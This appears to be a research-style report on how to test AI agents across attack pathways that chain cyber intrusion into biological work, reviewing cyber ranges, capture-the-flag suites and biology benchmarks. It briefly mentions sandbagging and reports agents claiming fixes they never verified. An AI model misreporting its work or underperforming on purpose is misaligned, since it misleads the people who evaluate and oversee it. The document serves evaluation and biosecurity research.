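# Testing AI agents on attack pathways that combine cyber operations and biology

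## What a combined cyber and biological test is

Companies that build large AI models, and several government institutes, test those models for skills that could help someone do serious harm. Much of the attention goes to hacking and to biological work that could contribute to a weapon. Testers mostly examine these two skills separately, with different tasks and scores for each. In a combined test, an AI system would have to complete a computer task and use the result in a biological one, or the reverse, and testers would score the whole run.

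People in the field use several of the relevant words loosely, and whether anyone needs a combined cyber and biological test depends partly on what that term covers.

### Agents, evaluations and threat models

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or laboratory software. For example, it might run a program, notice an error in the output and try again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A test score measures the model and scaffold together. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of more than 10,000 cybersecurity test items, performance differed by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how models and scaffolds were paired, in contests where agents both attack and defend.

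A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do, which may be more than it will do or is permitted to do. Models refuse some tasks, and a refusal looks like a failure on a score sheet. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, advises testers to find out whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. To limit refusals, developers run many biological evaluations after training a model to follow instructions but before adding safeguards.

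Evaluations come in several forms. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that yields scores comparable across models and over time. It is easy to repeat, and a program usually does the scoring. In a red-team exercise, people probe a model and adjust their approach as they learn how it responds. A controlled study measures how well people perform a task when one group has an AI system and another has only the resources people had before, such as internet search. The difference between the groups is the uplift. A benchmark score does not measure uplift, because an agent that completes a task unaided may help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all.

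A knowledge score does not show what an agent can carry out. The models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* scored about 70% on questions about security but only 20 to 40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. Those figures date from October 2025 and newer models will score differently, but the gap is a reason to distinguish questions from tasks when describing what a test measures.

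Each of these tests should be based on a threat model, which is an explicit description of who might cause harm, with what resources, and by what kind of pathway. An attack pathway is the sequence of stages an actor would follow to get from a starting position to causing harm. A stage is a part of the pathway that testers can run and score on its own, and a handover is the point where the result of one stage becomes the input to the next.

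The Frontier Model Forum describes two main ways developers turn a threat model into a test. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill whose absence would stop the actor, and testers check whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation assessment, testers run a substantial part of the scenario from end to end in a safe imitation. This takes more resources but does not depend on experts picking the right bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that the two types are not always clearly distinct. A combined test would usually be a threat simulation, but a short test of a single handover could be a bottleneck assessment if experts came to think that the handover was the hard part.

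### Cyberbiosecurity

An existing field, cyberbiosecurity, covers how someone could misuse, damage or exploit information, processes and materials where the life sciences and digital systems meet, and how to protect them. Researchers began using the name around 2018, as laboratories came to depend on online databases, automated equipment and design software.

The boundaries of cyberbiosecurity remain unsettled. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' research institute for disarmament, suggested that states could start by clarifying how broad the concept is, and pointed to the working group of the Biological Weapons Convention as a place to do it. Tia Pope, in a position paper for a 2026 workshop of the engineers' association IEEE, tried to settle the boundaries by defining cyberbiosecurity as the protection of systems whose cyber disruption can produce measurable biological consequences. Under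 this definition, whether a hospital, a farm or a brewery is covered depends on what would happen if its computers failed, regardless of its nominal sector.

Pope also surveyed the literature and kept 59 relevant publications from 1,140 search results. About 90% of them were conceptual papers or reviews. The exact share depends on what she counted as relevant, but test designers have few experiments to draw on.

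Cyberbiosecurity also includes cases that are unsuitable for a combined test. Suppose a faulty software update switches off a refrigerator and spoils a shelf of yeast samples. The case falls within cyberbiosecurity under Pope's rule because the consequence is biological, but causing it takes no knowledge of biology. A test built on this case would be a cyber test in a biological setting, whereas a combined test has to measure both cyber and biological skills.

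### The proposal that names the gap

*Cyber capabilities to biological harm* contains the clearest call for such tests. It is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people concerned with large-scale risks, and combines a short story with an excerpt from an application to mentor a research project. The applicant writes that technical evaluations "assess cyber and biological capabilities independently" and that few standard evaluation sets combine them. The long-term aim is a set of evaluations that measure an agent's skill across a whole pathway, from a first cyber foothold to a biological consequence.

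The project would produce a threat model rather than an evaluation, because the applicant argues that the threat model has to come first. The student who takes it on would work out which combinations of cyber and biological capabilities are most plausible, accessible and severe, trace how each would lead to harm, and list the capabilities each would require. The results would help others decide which combined evaluations to build first and where defenders could best interrupt a pathway. The applicant is mainly concerned with insiders, people who already have legitimate access to an organisation, and limits the work to infrastructure in the United States.

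The application went to SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month, part-time remote projects. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and included biosecurity for the first time. A proposal like this describes what someone hopes to find out. The post doesn't survey existing evaluations or give a count to support the word "dearth". It assumes that chaining the two capabilities is a reasonable way to cause harm, so it isn't evidence that the danger is large.

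Documents with no stake in the proposal give some support to the narrower claim that testers treat the domains separately. The Frontier Model Forum describes evaluations as structured tests of model capabilities "in a given domain", and lists weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomous AI research as separate areas of concern. The Forum's issue brief on biological safety evaluations sorts them into four "domains", all within biology: scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of biological work. No category in the brief covers a biological task that begins with the result of a cyber task, though the brief predicts that testers will come to need kinds of evaluation that fit none of its categories.

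This division may exist because developers' safety frameworks set a separate threshold for each area. A test in one area informs that area's threshold, but a result that spanned two areas would not clearly count toward either. This is an inference from how the frameworks work, and no developer has given it as a reason. It would explain why a gap in testing could persist even if everyone involved agreed that it existed.

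### Four kinds of test

"Combining" cyber and biology can mean several things, and most of them are already common. It helps to fix four terms.

In a combined test, a biological stage depends on the result of a cyber stage, or the reverse. A single-domain task is one task in one field, scored by itself. A multi-domain test contains cyber and biological items, none of which depends on another. A chained test within one domain has several stages, and each stage after the first uses the result of an earlier one.

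The table gives a harmless example of each. Every example uses a practice server built for the test, on which the agent starts without an account, and a set of growth readings for four batches of baker's yeast.

| Kind of test | What passes from one part to the next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-domain task | Nothing | Gain access to the practice server |
| Multi-domain test | Nothing | Gain access to the server; separately, read a printed chart and name the yeast batch that grew fastest |
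| Chained test within one domain | A result, within one field | Gain access to the server, find the growth table, then show whether anyone has altered it |
| Combined test | A result, from one field to the other | Gain access to the server, find the growth table, then use it to name the batch that grew fastest |

Chained tests are well established in cybersecurity. One example is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes two ways to score such work: by whether the agent reaches the final goal within a fixed budget, and by how well it does on the smaller tasks along the way. In biology, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended "whole-chain risk analysis", which studies how language models and biological software affect each stage of a process, not only the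 stages that are easy to test. The paper recommended this even though it concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk.

A combined test differs from other tests in having a handover between the cyber part and the biological part. The handover is real only if removing it would change what testers learn about the agent.

A tester can separate the biological stage from the cyber stage in two ways, and a careful tester would try both. The agent can start the biological stage with a correct copy of whatever the cyber stage should have produced, or with nothing from the cyber stage.

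In the yeast example, with invented numbers, the agent gets a growth table off the server in 60 of 100 linked runs. It then names the right batch in 36 of those 60, or 60%. When testers supply a clean copy of the table, the agent names the right batch in 80 of 100 runs. When they withhold the table, it is right in 25 of 100, the rate expected from guessing among four batches.

The withheld runs show that the biological stage depends on the table. A cyber test or a biology test alone would miss the gap between 60% and 80%. The agent may sometimes have taken a draft of the table instead of the final version, overlooked a column in different units, or spent most of its budget getting into the server. When the agent is given a clean copy, none of these problems can arise, so the score reflects only its skill at reading growth data. When it has to obtain the table itself, the score also reflects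 whether it can recognise a usable result, put it into the right form and use it in the biological stage.

If the agent had been right in, say, 78 out of 100 runs with no table, it would mean that the agent could answer from general knowledge or from a clue in the wording, and that the test did not really combine cyber operations and biology.

This comparison assumes that nothing else varies between the runs. The survey *LLM agents security duality* warns that results for cyber agents are often sensitive to operating conditions and that comparisons depend on matched settings. When testers cut the link, they have to keep the model, the scaffold, the time limit and the number of attempts the same. Otherwise, a drop in the score could come from less time or fewer attempts rather than from the loss of the handover.

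The criterion concerns what a test measures and leaves open whether the extra measurement is worth having. A test would still count as combined if the separate scores could have predicted its linked score, as might sometimes happen. In that case, the extra effort of running it would have produced no new information.

### Hard cases

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test to cover both biology and cybersecurity. Its questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security stand in for knowledge that a malicious actor might want. No question depends on the answer to another, so removing the cybersecurity questions would not change the biology score. WMDP is therefore a multi-domain test of knowledge, not a combined one. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among benchmarks for biological capabilities, which suggests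 that users take only the part they need.

An agent that writes code for a laboratory robot is harder to classify. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes this task and describes its tasks as requiring both biology and software expertise. The agent has to understand what the experiment calls for and write a program that makes the robot do it. The task arguably even contains a handover, since the agent first works out a procedure and then turns it into code, and supplying the procedure would surely change what the test measures.

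The robot task tests a single domain, biology, although it requires software skill. Cyber evaluations measure skill at attacking or defending the security of computer systems, which means gaining unauthorized access, keeping it, or stopping others from getting it. Programming a robot that the agent is allowed to program involves none of these. If "cyber" covered all skilled work with computers, the robot task would be a combined test, but so would most of modern biology, because biologists write software every day, and the term would be too broad to be useful. The robot task would become part of a combined test if the agent first had to do some security work and the program depended on what that work revealed.

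The criterion detects a real link between two stages, but someone has to decide beforehand which field each stage belongs to, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Anyone who publishes a test suite should state how they assigned stages to fields.

A test in which an agent runs a biological tool is also a chained test within one domain. Such a tool is specialised software, often an AI model itself, that predicts or designs biological molecules. The agent prepares an input, the tool returns a prediction, and the agent interprets it. The handover is real, because replacing the tool's output with a prepared file would change the test, but both sides of it are biological. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes how agents make these tools accessible to people who could not have run them before, and let experts generate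 and test far more designs. This kind of test is important because the risk GovAI describes does not require any cyber skill in the narrow sense.

Two separate tasks in one session make a multi-domain test with two items, though they can closely resemble a combined test. Suppose an agent gains access to the practice server and then, in the same session and with the same tools, answers a question about a yeast chart that the testers placed in its folder. A transcript would show cyber work followed by biological work, and a careless summary might report that the agent "completed a cyber and biological task". The test is not combined, because the agent used nothing from the first task in the second.

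Dropping the server task from that session might well change the score on the yeast question even if the two tasks aren't linked, because the agent would have more of its budget left and a shorter record of earlier steps to keep track of. A careless reading of the criterion would treat this change as a sign of a real link. Testers can avoid this mistake by removing only the handover. The agent still does a server task of the same length and uses as much of its budget, but then starts the yeast question from material that the testers supply. If the score stays the same, the two tasks were only scheduled one after the other.

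A variant of the session case is harder to classify. Suppose the practice server holds a password that opens the folder with the yeast chart. The biological task now depends on the cyber task, because an agent that fails the first never sees the second, and a smaller share of runs will succeed from start to finish. But the password carries no information about yeast. For runs that get through, the biological task is the same as if the folder had been open, and testing the two parts separately would have revealed as much about the agent's ability in biology. A strict reading of the criterion excludes this design, while a looser one would include it because real pathways also have access barriers. The strict reading is better for a test meant to find out something new, since anyone can combine two existing benchmarks by putting a password between them.

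### The search for an existing suite

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no published suite that meets the criterion. The closest result was Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which counts as a biological test for the reasons given above. Some large suites combine many kinds of test within a single field. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* has five categories, from knowledge questions to cyber ranges, and includes robot security challenges, but it has no biological stage.

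The search did not cover the system cards that developers publish with new models, where a developer could have briefly described a combined test. Testers also have reason to keep such work private, because a detailed account of a realistic pathway would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The more realistic the test, the stronger the case for saying little about it. Finding nothing in the open literature is therefore good evidence that no common standard exists, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tried to build a combined test.

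## What cyber evaluations measure and where they stop

No published suite joins the two fields, so anyone building a combined test would probably start from existing cyber tests. The three main formats, from least to most realistic, are puzzles with a hidden answer, tasks built on flaws in real software, and simulated networks. In each, the agent tries to do something that a computer's security should prevent. The formats differ in how much of the attack the agent must work out for itself and in how testers check whether it succeeded.

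### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a puzzle borrowed from security competitions. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a security weakness, and give the agent a connection to the system and a set of tools. The agent succeeds if it submits the flag. Scoring takes no judgement because a program checks the answer, and guessing the flag by luck is practically impossible.

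The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a suite of 95 short, self-contained security tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

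Such tasks are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from each other. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and it timed real experts on more than a third of them. Six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The model did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, which AISI considers fairly low.

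*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, which appeared in October 2025, reported the gap already described between security knowledge and performance in contests. It also found that models succeeded only 22% of the time on robotic targets, though one of its easier capture-the-flag sets was already too easy for the strongest models. AISI's later scores come from different tasks, so they don't show how much the gap between knowledge and performance has narrowed, but they show that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

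A comparison from RAND, an American research organisation, is more direct because the tasks stayed the same. In an earlier study, RAND gave participants up to eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag tasks, and some participants could use chatbots from August 2025. The uplift from the chatbots was too small to distinguish from chance, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using two models available in April 2026, it solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

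The RAND report's title goes somewhat beyond what the second experiment tested, because no novices took part in that experiment. The researchers wrote the prompts and inferred that anyone able to install the program could have written them too. This inference seems reasonable for these tasks because the prompts were so simple. It's weaker for a real attack, in which a novice would also have to choose a target and notice when the agent had gone wrong. The difference between the two experiments' results is also not an uplift figure, because the first measured uplift and the second measured what an agent can do almost alone.

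Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved time and money. Testers who want to score an agent's own work therefore have to reset the target between runs. In a combined test, the same precaution would apply to every file that one stage leaves for the next.

AISI began moving beyond capture-the-flag tasks well before models mastered them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders who monitor a system.

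### Tasks built on real software

A more realistic format uses flaws from real software. The agent receives a program's source code, or access to a working copy, and has to show that it has found a flaw. There is no flag to submit, so testers usually check the claim by running the program.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collects 920 such flaws from 139 open-source projects, whose maintainers had already disclosed and fixed them. In the full version of the task, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no hint about where the flaw is. It has to find a flaw, produce an input that crashes the program, and write a repair. Automated checks then test, in order, whether the input crashes the original software, whether the repair stops the crash, and whether the project's own tests still pass. A fourth check, used only for diagnosis, determines whether the agent repaired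 the recorded flaw or a different one.

In an easier version, the agent receives a crashing input and the error log and only has to write the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of tasks in the easier version and 19.2% in the full one. Like the yeast example, this is a chained test within one domain, with supplied and linked conditions.

The handover explains only part of the gap. Most of Opus 4.5's drop in the full version came from failing to find a flaw. It produced a working crash in only 24.9% of tasks and completed 19.2%, or about 77% of those in which it produced a crash. Newer models did better on the enlarged set of 920 tasks, and the pattern reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of tasks and completed 65.9%, or about 97% of those with a crash, compared with 87.1% when the researchers supplied the input.

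An agent that has just found a flaw may understand it better than one that reads about it in a log. The flaws an agent can find may also be easier to repair. GPT-5.4 was also often working on a different flaw, since only 22.2% of its full runs passed the fourth check. To isolate the effect of a handover, testers would have to compare linked and supplied runs on the same flaws.

The method of checking also limits what the benchmark covers. Shi and colleagues included only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because a standard tool can detect them when the program crashes. Other kinds of flaw don't show up this way. Even among memory errors, a small share of repairs passed every check without fixing the underlying defect. The researchers also found agents claiming to have repaired a flaw without verifying the repair, which is a good reason not to count an agent's own report towards its score.

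Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the commercial evaluator Irregular. Each challenge gives the agent a goal, a starting point and a real phone, database, hosted service or network with its normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws, so nobody knows beforehand whether a solution exists. It estimates the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. An agent succeeds fully if it recovers a hidden flag or puts the system into a specified state, and hidden markers show partial progress.

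OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top difficulty band, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that difficulty ratings assigned in advance don't match very well how difficult the tasks are for a model, though the pattern could also be due to chance if there were few challenges. Designers of a test combining cyber operations and biology would face a similar problem, with even less experience to draw on when rating tasks that link the two.

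### Cyber ranges

In a cyber range, testers give the agent a starting position in a simulated network and a goal. A run counts as complete if the agent reaches the goal, but testers can also count the steps it finished along the way.

AISI's first two ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system (the computers that run physical machinery). A later range, Zero Energy, simulates a better-protected company. The table lists the results AISI reported during 2026.

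| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
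| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the earlier one in three of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. Counting steps also gives a fuller picture than counting completions. In April, Mythos Preview finished 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16, though it never reached the end. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so these scores depend partly on how much computing the testers allowed.

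Zero Energy was a harder test. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The agent began without login details and had to obtain the credential for the main administrator account in the company's research network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI did not plant a route to this goal. The two Astra models devised their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run.

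Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A combined suite might take at least as long to build, since it needs experts from two fields, and its cyber stages could be out of date by the time it is ready.

The Zero Energy result needs some qualification because both Astra models ran with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, as is usual when testers measure capability. A configuration error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will fix the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This will help show whether the models can get in as well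 as what they can do once inside.

Other researchers cannot rerun AISI's ranges, because AISI keeps them private. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open alternative with two parts. The first has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The second has eight ranges with 156 machines in total, of which 113 are decoys or otherwise play no part in the intended attack. A program checks each claimed success against evidence from the system, such as a random string that the agent could only have read by getting into a database, or a marker file in a protected location.

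The best of the six agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the range tasks, averaged over three attempts. With detailed hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. These scores are hard to compare with AISI's higher ones, because the agents had at most two hours and 500 steps per range task and GPT-5.5 is two generations older than the models that solved Zero Energy. The same agent's progress also varied widely between attempts, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do.

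Liu and colleagues describe a failure that is especially relevant to a combined test. On a range with a path through several machines, agents took control of the first machine but didn't search it properly or recognise the information they needed for the next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a more general version of this problem, in which models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk from models, but these failures seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they mean that an agent can do less than its single-task scores suggest. The failures may also be temporary, as GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

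### What the scores leave out

In most of these tests, the agent succeeds by recovering a digital token (a flag, a credential or a random string), and a program confirms that it is the right one. Testers have good reason to use tokens, which are easy to check and leave little room for argument about whether the agent succeeded.

But an agent doesn't have to interpret a token. The token is either correct or not, and the agent can recover it without knowing what the surrounding data means. The handover in a combined test would involve something more like the growth table in the yeast example, which the agent has to interpret. Zero Energy comes close to this but doesn't reach it. Its fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and the agent's goal lies in the research network. Yet the score depends only on the administrator's credential, so an agent could get full marks without opening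 any research files.

Cyber evaluations also largely leave out defenders. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent is not penalized for setting off an alert. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to what the agent did. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result is not evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A 15-hour run gives a security team a lot of time to detect the agent.

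AgentCyberRange goes further than most evaluations by including protective software in some ranges and, in some, a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Agents adapted when the software blocked them, but they also set off decoys repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. It is still unclear how much a real defender would lower their scores. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) claims that attackers' success fell from 100% to 0% when an AI system defended the network, but it is a press release from a company that sells such systems and gives too little detail to support a general estimate. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but note that these cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

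In a combined test, a defender could affect both how many runs reach the biological stage and the quality of the material the agent brings to it. An agent that loses access early might leave with half a file or take the first version it finds. Testers who ran the cyber stage on an undefended network would then pass on better material than the agent would have obtained from a defended one, and the biological score would be too high.

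The most important omission for this report is that none of the tests described so far, with the possible exception of Cooling Tower, measures whether an agent can turn access to a network into an effect outside it. Stopping at the network is sensible for most cyber evaluations, because stolen data or loss of control is already the harm that testers are worried about, but in a pathway that ends in biology, either would be an intermediate result.

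### Industrial control as a precedent

Tests on industrial control systems come closest to scoring a consequence outside the network. AISI's posts report Cooling Tower results only as completed runs, so they don't show how much the score depends on a simulated physical effect. A test by the consultancy Booz Allen is clearer on this point. The company built an isolated imitation of a manufacturing plant with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and set AI models eight objectives. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight, and in the last they took control of the arm and moved it.

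Booz Allen both ran this test and supplied the account of it. It declined to name the two models it used and described the findings as preliminary, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). A person had to approve each step that exploited a weakness or could have a physical effect, so the result doesn't show what the agents would have managed unattended. The test does show that testers can observe a physical outcome directly and still keep it harmless, for example by letting an agent move an arm a short distance under supervision and treating that movement as evidence of success.

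When Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of the range. The failure therefore revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. A combined test has the same weakness if the biological stage comes last, which is another reason to include runs that start from supplied material.

The analogy with biology is weaker when it comes to feedback. Industrial equipment responds quickly, and agents use the response. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a model made a change, saw no effect on the operators' screens, worked out why and tried again. A biological experiment may take days, and a disappointing result can have many causes. An agent that depends on fast feedback could therefore do well in a simulated factory but badly in a laboratory.

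An agent with network access can also cause physical effects more directly in a factory than in most biological work. A factory controller carries out commands that arrive over the network, so an agent that controls it can move the machinery. Most biological work requires someone to obtain materials and handle them by hand. An automated laboratory whose equipment takes instructions from a computer is the closest to a factory, but an experiment there can fail even if the equipment carries out its instructions perfectly.

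Finally, an agent can cause a physical effect with very little knowledge of the physical process. Booz Allen's agent mapped the arm's safety zones and limits of movement before moving it, which takes some understanding of the equipment, but stopping a motor takes hardly any. A test that ended with a stopped motor would resemble the case of the spoiled yeast samples, in which causing a biological consequence takes no biological skill. Testers can use a sensor to confirm that an arm has moved, but they would need a reference answer or a biologist's judgement to confirm that an agent drew the right conclusion from a set of growth readings.

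## What biological evaluations measure and what they assume

To check an agent's biological work, some testers write questions and agree on the answers with experts beforehand. Others have a program check a file the agent produces, and a few test in a laboratory whether the experiment worked. Laboratory tests come closest to what people worry about, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from work done entirely on a computer.

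### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, often about why an experiment has failed. It has 322 questions, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity research group that built it. Many can't be answered without an image, and many draw on knowledge that people usually learn at the bench and seldom write down. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

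Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote an average score of 22.1% for virologists who answered questions in their own specialities with internet access. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested before, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten all the experts.

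The comparison is loose because experts often answered only a subset of the questions, while the model answered all of them. The number of questions also varies between accounts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists 279 questions in the full Virology Capabilities Test but uses only the 107 that need no image. Two scores on the test may therefore come from different sets of questions. The same report describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", which seems right.

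A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly probably adds little risk, whereas a model that does well might or might not help anyone in practice. High scores are hard to interpret partly because of how people write the questions. One older benchmark tests whether a model can find an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but someone doing the actual work could look up the correct version.

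In the developers' reports that Ho and Berg reviewed in June 2025, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions on very specialised topics, which models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must contain and points it must not. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it agreed to answer. This marking method would suit a combined test in which the agent has to explain what a set of results means, but someone with the right expertise would have to write the list for every question.

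### ABC-Bench

Agents can also do biological work at a computer, and ABC-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests them on three such tasks. In the fragment design task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can join into a longer one. In the robot task, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join them. The third task concerns the screening of DNA orders, and Liu and colleagues withhold its prompt.

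A program marks each submission against several criteria and gives partial credit. For the robot task, for example, it checks whether the agent calculated the right volumes and loaded the right equipment. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they paid biologists $200 per task, with a five-hour limit on each and no help from AI. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of Python programming. They spent 175 hours in total.

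| Task | Experts | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) |
| Laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the screening task, that conclusion can only apply to the four models with usable scores, since three others refused every run and one refused more than 90%. Some of the fragment design scores are also uncertain, because three models refused more than half of those runs.

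The experts' averages also need careful interpretation. Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, averaged 0.75 on fragment design, which was more than twice the experts' mean but only at the 58th percentile of the experts. For both figures to hold, about five of the twelve experts must have scored 0.75 or more, and the other seven close to zero. The low mean therefore reflects a split between experts who could do the task in the form that Liu and colleagues set it and experts who could not, rather than a group that typically scored slightly below the model.

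The task format probably explains much of the experts' lower performance. Every task required a program, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with dedicated software. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation but still found programming errors in several submissions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that experts fell behind most consistently on coding and were most competitive on the screening task, which depends more on biological creativity. The benchmark is good evidence that agents can do this work, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than the experts did.

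Liu and colleagues tested whether the robot programs worked outside a simulator by running them in a laboratory. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is older than most of the eight in the benchmark. A person gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, told it where the materials were and sent it photographs of the robot's work surface. When a program failed to load, the person passed the error message back to the model, which usually fixed the mistake at the first attempt. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing.

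The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents in the simulator often submitted programs without testing them properly, although they could have done so. In the laboratory, the person kept trying each program until it loaded, so no untested program was used. There were only three runs, and the errors were software errors, which show up within seconds. The experiments don't show whether the model could work out why an overnight reaction had failed.

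The three tasks correspond to stages of a longer process, but an agent's results on one don't carry over to the next, so every agent starts each task with the same material. SecureBio's ABLE, a set of nine protein design tasks, covers more of a single workflow in much the same way. When asked to choose the best designs, an agent chooses among eight that the testers prepared, regardless of what it designed earlier. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the ABLE tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

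### Choosing and running biological tools

In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could pick a suitable biological tool and get it to run.

The selection test had 61 questions, each asked both with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from. The agents could search the web. Thirty-two of the questions asked which tool performs a given function, and many models scored near 80% on these. The other 29 described a biological goal, and the agent had to work out what kind of tool would serve it. Many scores on these fell between about 30% and 70%.

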